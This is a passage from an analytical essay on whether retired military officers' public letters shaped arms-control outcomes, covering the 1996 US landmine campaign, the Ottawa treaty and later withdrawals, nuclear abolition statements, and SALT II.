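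Writers on civil-military relations worry that retired officers who enter politics make serving officers look political. Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly criticised two retired generals in 2016 for speaking at the parties' national conventions. He feared that politicians would start to wonder about the loyalties of the officers who advise them. A letter about landmines is much less partisan than a convention speech, and its signatories can claim relevant expertise. But the 1996 letter appeared in an election year and was addressed to one of the candidates. A president who notices who signed may consider more carefully what officers might say in retirement when he chooses his next chiefs.

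The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that civilian leaders in a democracy have the right to be wrong about defence. A president may therefore ban a weapon even if every general wants it. Recruiting generals to endorse a ban could strengthen the expectation that a president needs their approval, which would hurt the next campaign if it could not find any generals to support it.

Endorsements also invite counter-letters. The retired four-star generals who wrote to Clinton in 1997 outranked most of the people who had signed the campaigners' letter the year before. Once both sides have published letters, a senator who wants to avoid the issue can say that the experts disagree. This does serious harm only if the opposing generals would otherwise have kept quiet. If they would have lobbied in private anyway, a public letter at least lets campaigners answer them.

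### Where the views part

Historians could settle part of the argument over past bans by finding out when officials changed their minds. If a government moved after hearing from retired officers, while its serving military advice stayed the same, the officers probably mattered. Minutes showing that the ministry had already decided to scrap the weapon would support the utility explanation. Evidence that a letter hardened the chiefs' opposition or provoked generals who had been silent would support the critics who worry about harm.

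Experiments can show whether audiences believe soldiers about weapons. Campaigners need an effect that persists after the audience reads an opposing letter, preferably among legislators as well as voters. An experiment could also test whether people who hear that a weapon is "not essential" become more willing to accept it when told that it now works well. If they do, military arguments are displacing moral ones. Even a large effect on public opinion would not rule out the utility explanation, because a ministry can ignore the public.

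The utility explanation predicts that if autonomous weapons win battles that piloted drones lose to jamming, the major military powers will refuse a ban, however many generals sign calls for one. If one of those powers accepted a binding instrument against the firm advice of its serving military chiefs, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. If autonomous weapons proved disappointing and were then banned, the ban would be much less useful for judging between the explanations, since all of them can account for it.

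People also disagree about the independence of retired officers. Evidence that signatories mostly follow their politics or the arms companies that employ them would weaken the campaigners' case and strengthen the worry about politicisation.

The last dispute is about whether military expertise covers advanced AI. Hill and Gerras are confident that AI can surpass human decision-making in war, and say that Einstein and the village idiot will look alike next to an advanced system. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, doubts this. He and Gerras have both commanded infantry, so that experience does not lead officers to a single view of what computers will be able to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* assigns a leading role to the people who build the technology. Campaigners who rely on officers would need to show that command experience helps people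 judge whether an AI system will stay under control, for instance with evidence that officers predict its failures better than other informed people do. If it only helps them judge how armed forces would use such a system, officers could still give valuable evidence about military AI, but they would have no special authority on loss of control.

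## Did retired officers change the outcome on landmines?

The American campaign against landmines recruited retired officers, including a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the American commander in the Gulf War. The United States still refused to sign the Ottawa treaty, which more than 120 other governments signed in December 1997, so the officers lost the decision that mattered most to them. They may still have softened American policy or helped the campaign abroad, and the order of events gives some idea of how much.

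### Veterans, a senator and the Red Cross

Bobby Muller's Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation became involved in the landmine issue through its medical work. In 1991 it started a programme in Cambodia to fit artificial legs, and Muller later said that treating thousands of patients had turned a vague awareness of mines into a deep commitment. Chester writes that Muller went to Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans in 1992 and told them his clinics could help victims but could not deal with the source of the problem. Muller also helped found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, according to Defense One (2020).

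Leahy soon won a one-year ban on exporting antipersonnel mines, which Congress passed in 1992 and later extended for three years. The ban barely restricted the American armed forces, since they could still use their own mines. The State Department remarked that the country exported so few mines that the ban would have little practical effect.

*Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), examined wars since 1940 and concluded that armies had rarely used mines as international law requires, and that mines had little or no effect on the outcome of the fighting. The ICRC reported that serving and retired officers from eight countries unanimously agreed to these conclusions at a meeting in Geneva that February. Senior officers from 18 countries had endorsed them by the time the Phnom Penh Post published *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"*.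 According to the ICRC, another ten officers, from countries including Ukraine, reviewed the study in Nairobi in 2004 and reaffirmed it, adding that nothing could justify the use of antipersonnel mines.

The study had an advantage over a letter from retired Americans, because its officers came from several armies and some were still serving. But the Red Cross chose whom to invite, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what officers in general thought. The study also used a demanding test, which was whether mines affected who won the war. The Pentagon's argument was that mines save platoons, and a minefield can do that without changing the outcome of a war.

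### The spring of 1996

In 1995 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to members of the House to oppose Leahy's proposed moratorium on using mines. By March 1996 he had ordered a formal review of the military's opposition to a ban, and a Pentagon official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate all anti-personnel landmines".

Chester describes several events in between. In December 1995 American troops went to Bosnia, where hundreds of thousands of mines lay under the frozen ground. In January Shalikashvili flew there with President Clinton and Senator Charles Robb, a former Marine officer. On the flight Robb described watching a mine in Vietnam kill an engineer a few yards ahead of him. Robb's men searched for half an hour and found one boot with a foot in it. In early March Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the United Nations, came back from Angola and wrote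 to the president and senior defence officials that existing policy would not get rid of mines in their lifetimes. Somebody leaked her letter to the New York Times, which reported it on March 17 along with news of the review.

The retired commanders' open letter appeared in the same newspaper on April 3, too late to have caused the review. Shalikashvili's change of mind was the most promising development the campaign saw in the Pentagon. If a veteran influenced him before the letter appeared, it was more likely Robb than any of the signatories, and Robb was only one of several influences.

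The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War; David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and John Galvin, a former NATO commander in Europe. Chester counts 14 signatories, but The Independent's *Schwartzkopf calls for ban on mines* (1996) reports Schwarzkopf and 14 others, which matches the usual figure of 15. In places the wording shows that Muller's foundation had drafted the letter. Near the end, for example, the officers "agree with and endorse these views", which people would not normally write in a letter they had drafted themselves.

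The signatories compared mines to poison gas, because both are hard to control and can hurt the side that uses them. They said mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year. They also presented a ban as narrow, saying it would not cover anti-tank mines or Claymores, which a soldier normally sets off by hand, and would not lead to bans on other weapons.

General Dennis Reimer, the Army's chief of staff, worried that giving up landmines would lead to the loss of other weapons. The journalist Mark Perry, who was working with Muller at the time, writes in The American Conservative's *Not Even the Military Thinks Landmines Are a ‘Vital Tool’* that Reimer asked which service would lose its weapons next once campaigners had forced the Army to give up mines.

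Mark Perry also describes a retired general trying to persuade a serving one. He writes that in the two weeks after the March 17 article, Shalikashvili asked more than a dozen senior commanders whether they would accept a ban. Only General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, refused. Muller told Mark Perry to find retired officers who could change Luck's mind, and James Hollingsworth, who had held a senior command in Korea two decades earlier, agreed to telephone him. Luck told Hollingsworth, "You're not the commander here now", and did not change his position.

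Mark Perry believes the military would probably have recommended a ban if Luck had agreed to one. Perry was a participant writing 24 years later, and Chester's account is more complicated, since the March 17 article already named Reimer and the Marine commandant, Charles Krulak, as the strongest defenders of keeping some mines. In both accounts, Korea was the main obstacle. If Mark Perry has his dates right, Luck had refused before the open letter appeared, and the letter contained nothing likely to change his mind. Hollingsworth knew Korea as well as any retired officer could, and Luck dismissed him simply because he no longer held the command.

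After April 3 the government moved away from a ban. By the middle of the month the Pentagon and the National Security Council staff were proposing to renounce all antipersonnel mines, but only in 2010. Until then the military would keep long-lived mines for Korea, the Persian Gulf and combat rescue missions. On April 17 the Pentagon gave Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran and senior civilian official, until five o'clock to clear his desk. He had publicly called for the Pentagon to outlaw mines as it had chemical weapons.

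The final policy of May 16 dropped the Gulf and rescue exceptions, but it also dropped the 2010 date. It allowed the use of self-destructing mines everywhere until an international ban took effect. Human Rights Watch counted about four million long-lived mines and ten million self-destructing ones in the American stockpile. It said the policy would destroy three-quarters of the long-lived mines, which is about three million, or just over a fifth of the whole stockpile.

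The campaign attacked every exception, so the signatories may have helped to get the two exceptions removed, but Leahy and most of the newspapers attacked every exception too. There is better evidence that the signatories affected how the government presented its policy. The administration had rejected their letter's main request, but Chester notes that Shalikashvili telephoned the retired officers before the announcement to ask them to endorse the policy. Some had apparently expected it to go further, and Lieutenant General Henry Emerson refused to attend the ceremony in protest, though Jones did attend.

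Chester also thinks the letter put Shalikashvili in an impossible position, because he had to either defend a policy that fellow generals were publicly attacking or join them and lose his standing inside the government. That may have hardened him against a ban, as critics of such letters would expect, but his objections to a ban in Korea would explain the same behaviour.

### The letters of July 1997

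Canada invited governments to Ottawa in autumn 1996 to begin drafting a complete ban, and by the following summer more than 100 had committed to it. In Washington, Leahy and Senator Chuck Hagel sponsored a bill to stop spending on new deployments of antipersonnel mines from January 2000. Both sides of the American debate produced new military evidence in July 1997.

The campaign's evidence came from fifteen volumes on mine warfare that an Army engineering agency compiled in 1972. Human Rights Watch obtained them and published extracts with Muller's foundation. Besides recording the American-made parts in enemy mines in Vietnam, the volumes showed that American defensive minefields caused more of the Army's mine casualties in the Korean War than enemy mines did. The Army also lost 100,000 mines from a single shipment of 120,000. In Vietnam, the enemy dug up 10,000 of the 30,000 mines in one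 American field and could use them again. Some officers had objected to mines for decades. Human Rights Watch quotes a Marine captain, Richard Smith, who wrote in 1954 that the people who knew mines best hated them "with a passion".

The report's press release attributed a third of casualties in Vietnam to mines alone, but the report itself attributes them to mines and booby traps together. The records are also much better on the harm mines did than on the harm they prevented, because an army can count the soldiers who step on its own mines but not the attacks that a minefield deterred. The report acknowledges that mines may have protected some American lives.

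The serving chiefs responded to the bill on July 10 in a letter to Strom Thurmond, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Shalikashvili, his deputy Joseph Ralston, all the service chiefs and nine unified commanders, who each run American operations in a region or of a particular kind, signed it. They argued that self-destructing mines protect a unit's flanks, help shape the battlefield and make other weapons more effective, and that giving them up before a replacement existed would "unnecessarily endanger U.S. military forces". But they supported the president's policy of eventually ending reliance on mines. In Wilson Quarterly's *Defending Land Mines*, Troxell argues that mines matter most to ground forces that arrive outnumbered, as American troops often expect to at the start of a war.

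On July 21 the 24 retired four-star generals sent Clinton their counter-letter. Kozaryn reports that they included John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander in Europe and secretary of state; and six former commandants of the Marine Corps. They called the responsible use of mines "indispensable" to the safety of American troops in many situations, including some peacekeeping missions. They also cited studies suggesting that American and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35 percent without self-destructing mines.

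In a battle that would otherwise cause 1,000 casualties, a 35 percent increase would mean 350 more. That is a serious increase, but it is an upper limit and depends on the studies' assumptions. For example, a force that loses its mines and changes nothing else will suffer more casualties than one that has replaced them with more sensors and artillery. The 1996 signatories had claimed that banning mines would not undermine the safety of American forces, so the two groups of retired officers disagreed on this point.

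Their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. The Army's records describe long-lived mines, which an enemy can dig up and which stay dangerous for years. The 35 percent figure is for self-destructing mines. It's quite possible that long-lived mines killed more Americans than they saved and that self-destructing mines would save more than they killed. A letter to The New York Times (1998) proposed a treaty banning all mines, including anti-tank mines, that did not self-destruct or deactivate themselves. But many governments would have had to give up cheap mines while the United States kept its expensive ones, and the negotiators of the Ottawa treaty had already rejected an exemption for self-destructing mines.

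### Korea and the refusal to sign

In September 1997, at the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for several changes to the treaty, above all permission to keep using mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and on September 17 Clinton announced that he would not sign.

The Pentagon argued that it needed mines in Korea because North Korea had a million troops facing a narrow border close to Seoul. A spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* that mines would not stop those troops but could slow them until other weapons arrived. Defense Secretary William Perry had said in April 1996 that without mines a war there would kill thousands more American and South Korean soldiers, and tens of thousands of civilians. Commanders in Seoul welcomed Clinton's decision.

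The same newspaper reported that the American mines were in warehouses near the border, and that troops would lay them only when intelligence showed an invasion was imminent. The mines' value therefore depended on having enough warning to lay a very large number of them. Emerson said he had "always been convinced" that mines did more harm than good in Korea. But neither he nor Hollingsworth had access to the current plans, so Clinton had to weigh their experience against the word of a commander who would have to fight the war.

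Historians of the decision disagree about why the campaign lost. Chester stresses how firmly officials stood together and how vulnerable the president was on military matters. Clinton's advisers reportedly wanted him to side with the Pentagon because they feared another quarrel like the one over gay people in the military, which had hurt him at the start of his presidency. Sigal's *Negotiating Minefields*, which draws on internal documents and interviews, traces the defeat to infighting within the administration, the Pentagon and the campaign. The two accounts can be partly reconciled by timing, since officials argued quite openly in March 1996 and stopped after Connolly's dismissal in April.

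If Clinton gave in because he feared a quarrel with the serving chiefs, he lacked political cover, which was one of the main things the letter was meant to provide. Schwarzkopf still supported a ban in September 1997. But retired generals could only defend the president after the chiefs had started a quarrel.

There is also some evidence that the chiefs were defending the military's control over its choice of weapons, as well as mines themselves. Mark Perry recounts a conversation that Leahy had several years later with General Eric Shinseki, who had lost part of a foot to a mine in Vietnam and later succeeded Reimer. Shinseki told him that the Army did not want, need or use mines, but that "we're not going to get rid of them". The account is second-hand and comes from an opponent of mines. If Shinseki did say it, the Army cared mostly about who chooses its weapons, and retired officers would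 not have met its main objection by proving that mines were useless. The remark would also count against the utility explanation, according to which armies give up weapons they do not need.

Clinton left open the possibility of signing later. He promised to end the use of antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and aimed to have alternatives for Korea ready by 2006, according to *The Psychological Effects*, a study of how mines affect soldiers. In May 1998 his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told Leahy that the United States would sign by 2006 if it had found and fielded "suitable alternatives". A Heritage Foundation commentary objected that there were none. Robert Gard, the retired general who advised Muller's foundation, told the Stanley Foundation that the Pentagon had little reason to look for alternatives or to judge any of them suitable. The United States did not sign in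 2006 or afterwards.

### The countries that joined

Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and several other countries had already renounced mines by mid-March 1996, so the American generals' letter cannot have persuaded them. In April Germany was destroying its stock, and its defence minister, Volker Rühe, asked the foreign minister to declare that the country rejected mines altogether. Later that month Britain reversed its position and backed an international ban.

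A comparison with these countries would be most useful if it showed what their serving chiefs had advised. Rühe's request suggests that his ministry was not fighting to keep mines, but he was a politician and could have overruled his generals. The announcements by Canada, Britain and Belgium don't show what their chiefs advised either. If the chiefs had told ministers that mines were dispensable, the three governments gave up little and did not need retired officers' help. If ministers overruled the chiefs, campaigners and public opinion must have counted for more there than in Washington.

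The comparison would be imperfect even with that evidence. None of the three had a commitment comparable to the American one in Korea, so mines were probably less useful to them. Campaigners also have the most reason to recruit generals where they expect the armed forces to resist. The United States stayed out of the treaty even though famous retired generals supported the campaign, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that such generals are useless.

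Finland is a harder test of the utility explanation. It has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, which has never joined the treaty, and it did not join until 2012. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, writes that Finland gave up its mines despite an overwhelming belief that its defence doctrine depended on them. In Majamaa's view, the government saw a strong and cohesive international community as part of Finland's security too.

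President Obama later went against his chief military adviser too. *Obama Says No to Landmines* (Groves and Bromund, 2014), which criticizes Obama's policy, quotes General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calling antipersonnel mines "an important tool" in March 2014. Six months after Dempsey's remark, Obama banned American forces from using them outside Korea. Serving officers therefore could not always block restrictions, although Obama kept the exception the military had fought hardest for.

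### Military advice and the return of mines

The Finnish armed forces began to reconsider mines in the summer of 2024. That November their commander, General Janne Jaakkola, publicly called for a discussion about using them again, according to GPS Daily's *Finland mulls reintroduction of banned anti-personnel mines*. The defence ministry said that lessons from Ukraine and the worsening security situation had prompted the assessment. Serving commanders are seldom free to campaign for a ban, but they can call for a weapon's return if their government is willing to listen.

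Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 in 2025 to leave the landmine ban treaty (Counter-IED Report, *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*). The withdrawal took effect on January 10, 2026, and the armed forces then began buying mines and preparing to train with them (Defence Industry Europe, *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*). By October the government was moving to restart production at home (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) puts the order at one million mines for €100 million, about €100 each, with contracts due by late 2027 and production from 2028.

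Anna Savolainen's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, published by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) in November 2026, attributes Finland's reversal mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. It also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy. Military judgement was therefore central to the decision, but it was not the only factor. Finland's generals had presumably valued mines in 2012 as well, but by 2025 Russia looked more dangerous to everyone else.

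Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also border Russia, said they were leaving because the security situation had worsened. Poland's withdrawal was the last of the five to take effect, on February 20, 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let countries withdraw while they are at war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The other member states rejected Ukraine's suspension. Landmine Monitor, which tracks the treaty, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020.

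American policy has changed direction repeatedly since Obama's restrictions:

- In January 2020 the Trump administration lifted the geographic limits and let regional military commanders decide on use, a power that FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, notes had belonged to civilian leaders.
- In June 2022 President Biden restored most of the limits outside Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*.
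- In November 2024 Biden made an exception and approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that the Ukrainians needed things to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, quotes him). Biden agreed to a second batch twelve days after the first, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts.
- On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the rules that carried out Biden's policy. Under his interim rules, commanders may use mines anywhere in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, but only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them.

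Party control of the White House accounts for most of the changes in landmine policy, though Ukraine's need explains the exception in 2024. The military value of mines did not change as often. It is also hard to credit military advice with the latest change, because Hegseth listed what he expected the new policy to contain, including no geographic limits, in the same Pentagon memorandum in which he ordered the review (Department of War, 2025). He gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs 45 days to report on gaps in the forces' ability to block an enemy's path, and required the full review within 90 days.

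The Army is meanwhile developing new ways to lay mines. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 soldiers in Michigan tested a driverless version of the Army's Volcano dispenser, which laid two minefields without human help. The Volcano can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres.

### Evidence that would settle the question

On the evidence so far, the 1996 letter probably did not change the American decision. The Pentagon had begun its review before the letter appeared, Luck had probably refused by then too, and the policy that followed left most of the stockpile in place. Whether retired officers helped produce the treaty itself is less settled, mainly because the Red Cross study presented military doubts about mines to many governments at once.

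The Joint Chiefs' own papers from March to May 1996 could confirm or overturn the first judgement. They should show when Luck replied and whether Shalikashvili had drafted a recommendation before April 3. If the drafts from before and after that date are much the same, the letter had little effect on the substance. If the Gulf and rescue exceptions disappeared after officials discussed the signatories' objections, the letter had some effect. If the chiefs had drafted an acceptance of a ban and dropped it because the letter angered them, the letter did harm.

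To judge whether military voices helped the treaty as a whole, historians would need the dated written advice that chiefs of staff in Canada, Britain and Belgium gave their ministers, and evidence of whether those chiefs had read the Red Cross study. If a chief dropped his objections after reading it, that would be strong evidence that military voices helped, especially if he had defended mines a year earlier. The studies behind the 35 percent figure would also show whether American forces had an acceptable replacement for self-destructing mines. If they had none, better-known signatories would probably have made no difference.

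## What retired commanders achieved on nuclear weapons, and what they did not

Eight months after retired American commanders published their letter on landmines, a larger and more international group of officers called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Governments cut their arsenals in the years that followed but did not move to abolish them. Other retired commanders have asked for less, urging the US Senate to approve particular arms treaties. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and New START in 2010, but rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Several officers took part in more than one of these debates, so comparing the outcomes helps show whether the speaker or the request mattered more.

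### The NATO generals of the 1980s

In 1981 retired officers from several NATO countries formed Generals for Peace and Disarmament. They opposed NATO's plan to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and one of them, Gert Bastian, had left the West German army over it. NATO began deploying the missiles in 1983 anyway. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to scrap them, along with the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter. The treaty did not vindicate the generals, because NATO governments could argue that deployment had led the Soviet Union to agree to it.

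Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later wrote that the service had secretly helped fund the group. The officers may have believed everything they said and known nothing about the money. But people had listened to them because they seemed to be speaking against their own side's interests, and Wolf's account gave critics a reason to doubt that. Michael Harbottle, a British brigadier in the group, went on to help organise the nuclear statements of 1996.

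### Butler and Goodpaster

Lee Butler, a US Air Force general, knew more about nuclear war planning than almost anyone. From 1991 to 1994 he led Strategic Air Command and then its successor, US Strategic Command, which controls all the country's long-range nuclear forces. Butler (1996), in *National Press Club Remarks*, recalled that he had certified hundreds of crews for nuclear missions, approved thousands of targets and investigated "a distressing array of accidents and incidents". He had retired less than three years before the speech, so opponents could hardly call his knowledge out of date.

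On December 4, 1996, Butler and Andrew Goodpaster, a retired Army general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe from 1969 to 1974, issued a joint statement in Washington. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996) reprints it. They argued that the end of the Cold War had sharply reduced the usefulness of nuclear weapons, and that conventional forces could deter or defeat any opponent without nuclear arms, even one with chemical or biological weapons. They said the dangers remained, including accidents, unauthorised launches, theft and the spread of the weapons to more countries. They wanted the United States and Russia to lead in cutting arsenals to the lowest verifiable level, and governments to take the weapons off alert and store the warheads. Complete elimination was the "ultimate objective", but they admitted that nobody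 could say when, or whether, it would be feasible.

Butler's own speech went further. He attacked nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, arguing that it assumes hostility and encourages governments to keep forces on high alert. He said a few countries could not keep claiming nuclear weapons as their privilege and expect the rest to do without. He also said that if the United States used one, whatever the provocation, its standing would never recover. He answered people who called abolition utopian by saying that, for him, the utopian dream had been ending the Cold War.

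The next day, retired generals and admirals from 17 countries released a statement of their own in London. The published list has 61 names, though news reports usually said 60. It includes 19 Americans and 18 Russians, but nobody from China or Israel. The signatories named in *Statement on Nuclear Weapons by International Generals and Admirals* (1996) include two former NATO commanders in Europe, a former chief of Britain's defence staff and Charles Horner, who had run the air campaign in the Gulf War. John Galvin, one of the two NATO commanders, had also signed the landmine letter.

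The international group proposed that the United States and Russia cut to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each as a next step. At the time, the START II treaty, which Russia had not ratified, would have allowed each country up to 3,500. Under the group's proposal, Britain, France, China and the undeclared nuclear states would then join talks on reducing all arsenals to the hundreds. The officers accepted that nuclear powers would not agree to a timetable for abolition. They also said abolition would require worldwide inspections and an agreed way to stop a cheating country by force.

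Officials responded mostly to the call to eliminate nuclear weapons. According to wire reports quoted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Defense Secretary William Perry said he did not believe in "unilaterally eliminating our nuclear weapons", which neither group of officers had suggested. He favoured deep, fast cuts, but only if they took account of other countries' arsenals. James Goodby, who had negotiated with Russia on dismantling warheads, called abolition an "unreasonable goal" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Allies in the Bid To Ban Nuclear Arms*, though he too wanted to press ahead with lower limits.

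### The Senate hearing

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the generals' proposals on February 12, 1997. Goodpaster testified, but Butler did not. *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1997), the hearing transcript, shows that two civilians spoke against abolition: Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Richard Perle, a senior defence official under President Reagan.

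Slocombe pointed out that the United States had already accepted nuclear disarmament as a distant goal when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he objected to treating it as a near-term aim. Even if every nuclear power agreed to disarm, he said, the agreement would have to hold during a war between countries that still knew how to build the bomb, and each would be tempted to start building before the other did. He credited the international group with facing the problem of enforcement, which he said other advocates of abolition often ignored.

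Perle argued that nobody could ever verify a complete ban, because nuclear weapons are small and countries are large. His argument is strongest when arsenals are close to zero. Ten hidden bombs would barely affect the balance between two countries with 3,000 warheads each, but would give their owner a monopoly if everybody else had none. Every government would therefore be afraid to give up its last few weapons, and many would cheat.

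Perle also said that policymakers should not give "undue weight to the opinions of military men" on political questions, especially "when the stars are not on their uniforms but in their eyes". He noted that two of the Russian signatories held leading positions on committees of the Russian parliament, which had still not ratified START II, and suggested that they spend their time finding the votes to ratify it.

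Perle was partly right about Butler's authority. Butler had unusual knowledge of accidents, war plans and the risks of keeping missiles on alert, and few civilians could contradict him on those subjects. He had learned much less from his command about whether China would hide warheads or whether American disarmament would discourage other countries from building their own. His experience therefore supported smaller arsenals and lower alert levels better than it supported abolition. But Perle's predictions about cheating were also political judgments, and he had no special knowledge to support them.

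Goodpaster's testimony narrowed the disagreement. He told the senators that arguing over complete abolition was "diversionary" for the time being and suggested that each nuclear power keep 100 to 200 weapons. The general who most wanted abolition was not there to answer questions. Slocombe thought a force that size might not survive a surprise attack and could leave the United States able to threaten only cities. Still, he supported further cuts, and Perle agreed that the stockpile was larger than deterrence required. Senator Ted Stevens said he had been taken with the generals' statement but understood the issue much better after reading Goodpaster's submission.

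### What happened to the proposals

In *A Post-Cold War Nuclear Strategy Model*, a paper for a US Air Force research institute, Hall, Capello and Lambert (1998) asked why the eminent officers' proposal to eliminate nuclear weapons had prompted so short a debate in the Pentagon and Congress. They suggested that it may have been too extreme to threaten anyone, because officials were sure the United States would never give up all its warheads. They also thought the proposal might have the benefit of making a limit of 1,000 warheads look moderate.

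Serving military leaders advised against the generals' proposals. In February 1997 Eugene Habiger, who then led Strategic Command, warned that "radical reductions" or taking the whole force off alert could make a crisis more dangerous. Some retired commanders were as critical. Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, told Hall and colleagues that 2,500 warheads was a "firebreak", below which the country would need a new strategy of deterrence. Butler had more expertise than almost any civilian, but not more than Russell Dougherty, who had also led Strategic Air Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Abolition* (1998) answered Butler by quoting Dougherty, who found the idea of a disarmed United States facing a nuclear-armed rogue state "terrifying".

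In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads each in a future START III treaty. Cerniello (1998) reports in *International Group Issues Call For Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* that Butler later listed this among the signs of progress since the statements, along with a Pentagon study of ways to take weapons off alert. But the administration had already been moving that way. Before the generals spoke, Perry had told the Russian parliament in Moscow that new talks could follow once it ratified START II. START II never took effect, and the two governments never concluded START III.

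On one question American policy appears to have gone against the generals' advice. Clinton issued new secret guidance on nuclear weapons in November 1997. According to press reports that Hall and colleagues cite, it allowed for using them to deter or answer chemical and biological attacks, the role that Butler and Goodpaster had said conventional forces could fill. (A White House official denied that the guidance gave nuclear weapons a larger role.)

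Butler claimed a more modest achievement, "a legitimate public debate". The Federation of American Scientists, a group that favours arms control, had written in February 1997 that the officers were making it respectable to want a world without nuclear weapons. They may have done so. In 2000 the nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Butler had called for an unequivocal commitment in 1996, but so had many non-nuclear governments and the Canberra Commission, an international panel on which he sat. He can therefore claim only a small share of the credit. In 2007 Perry joined Henry Kissinger and two other elder statesmen in calling for a world free of nuclear weapons, and President Obama adopted the goal two years later. By then more than a decade had passed since Butler's 1996 call, so the officers' influence is hard to judge.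 None of this produced a plan to eliminate the weapons.

Butler had changed more while he was in uniform than after he retired. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, as commander he reviewed the targets in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe one by one and removed about three-quarters of them. He needed a government that wanted a smaller target list, but he did not need to persuade the public.

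### SALT II and the officers who opposed it

The SALT II treaty of 1979 shows what retired officers can do against an agreement. It set equal ceilings on American and Soviet missile launchers and heavy bombers. President Carter signed it in June, but the Constitution also required approval by two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if every senator took part.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff testified that the SALT II treaty was a "modest but useful" step, but they had been less positive in a secret memorandum to Defense Secretary Harold Brown during the negotiations. They called the emerging treaty "at best an imperfect vehicle" for American interests and said they would have preferred deeper cuts on both sides. They wanted clear limits on how many warheads each Soviet missile could carry, and access to the radio signals from Soviet missile tests to check compliance. They also feared that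 the treaty would make the public complacent about Soviet strength, and insisted that it was no substitute for new American weapons. They asked Brown to pass the memorandum to the president, but he apparently did not.

Edward Rowny, an Army lieutenant general who represented the chiefs in the negotiations, retired in protest and became one of the main witnesses against the treaty. He says in his *Engineer Memoirs* that the chiefs supported him until the White House put great pressure on them, and that only the Marine commandant resisted. The memorandum suggests a less dramatic change, since the chiefs were already prepared before the talks ended to call the treaty "modest but useful" if the remaining problems were solved.

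Other retired officers joined Rowny. Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy, said SALT II committed the country to "nuclear inferiority", according to United Press International's *Two Former Officials Split on SALT Pact* (1979). A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs said in *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film critical of the treaty, that he had backed SALT I because President Nixon had firmly promised to modernise American forces.

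The chiefs' support did help with some senators. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* reported in the summer of 1979 that John Glenn, a former Marine pilot, had come to share their view that the treaty was modest but useful, though he still wanted proof that the United States could detect cheating. It also described two other senators asking for the messages between the negotiators and the chiefs, evidently because they suspected that the chiefs' private views were less favourable than their testimony.

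Rowny estimated that by late autumn the treaty had about 55 votes, some 12 short. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never voted. The officers probably made the treaty harder to pass, but so did the loss of American listening posts in Iran, which had tracked Soviet missile tests. Even Rowny, who had good reason to emphasise his own side's part in the defeat, thought the invasion ended the chances of a treaty already in trouble.

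### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 to 48 in October 1999. Both votes took place under the same president and the same 55 to 45 Republican majority, and both treaties had the support of the serving Joint Chiefs of Staff and several former chairmen.

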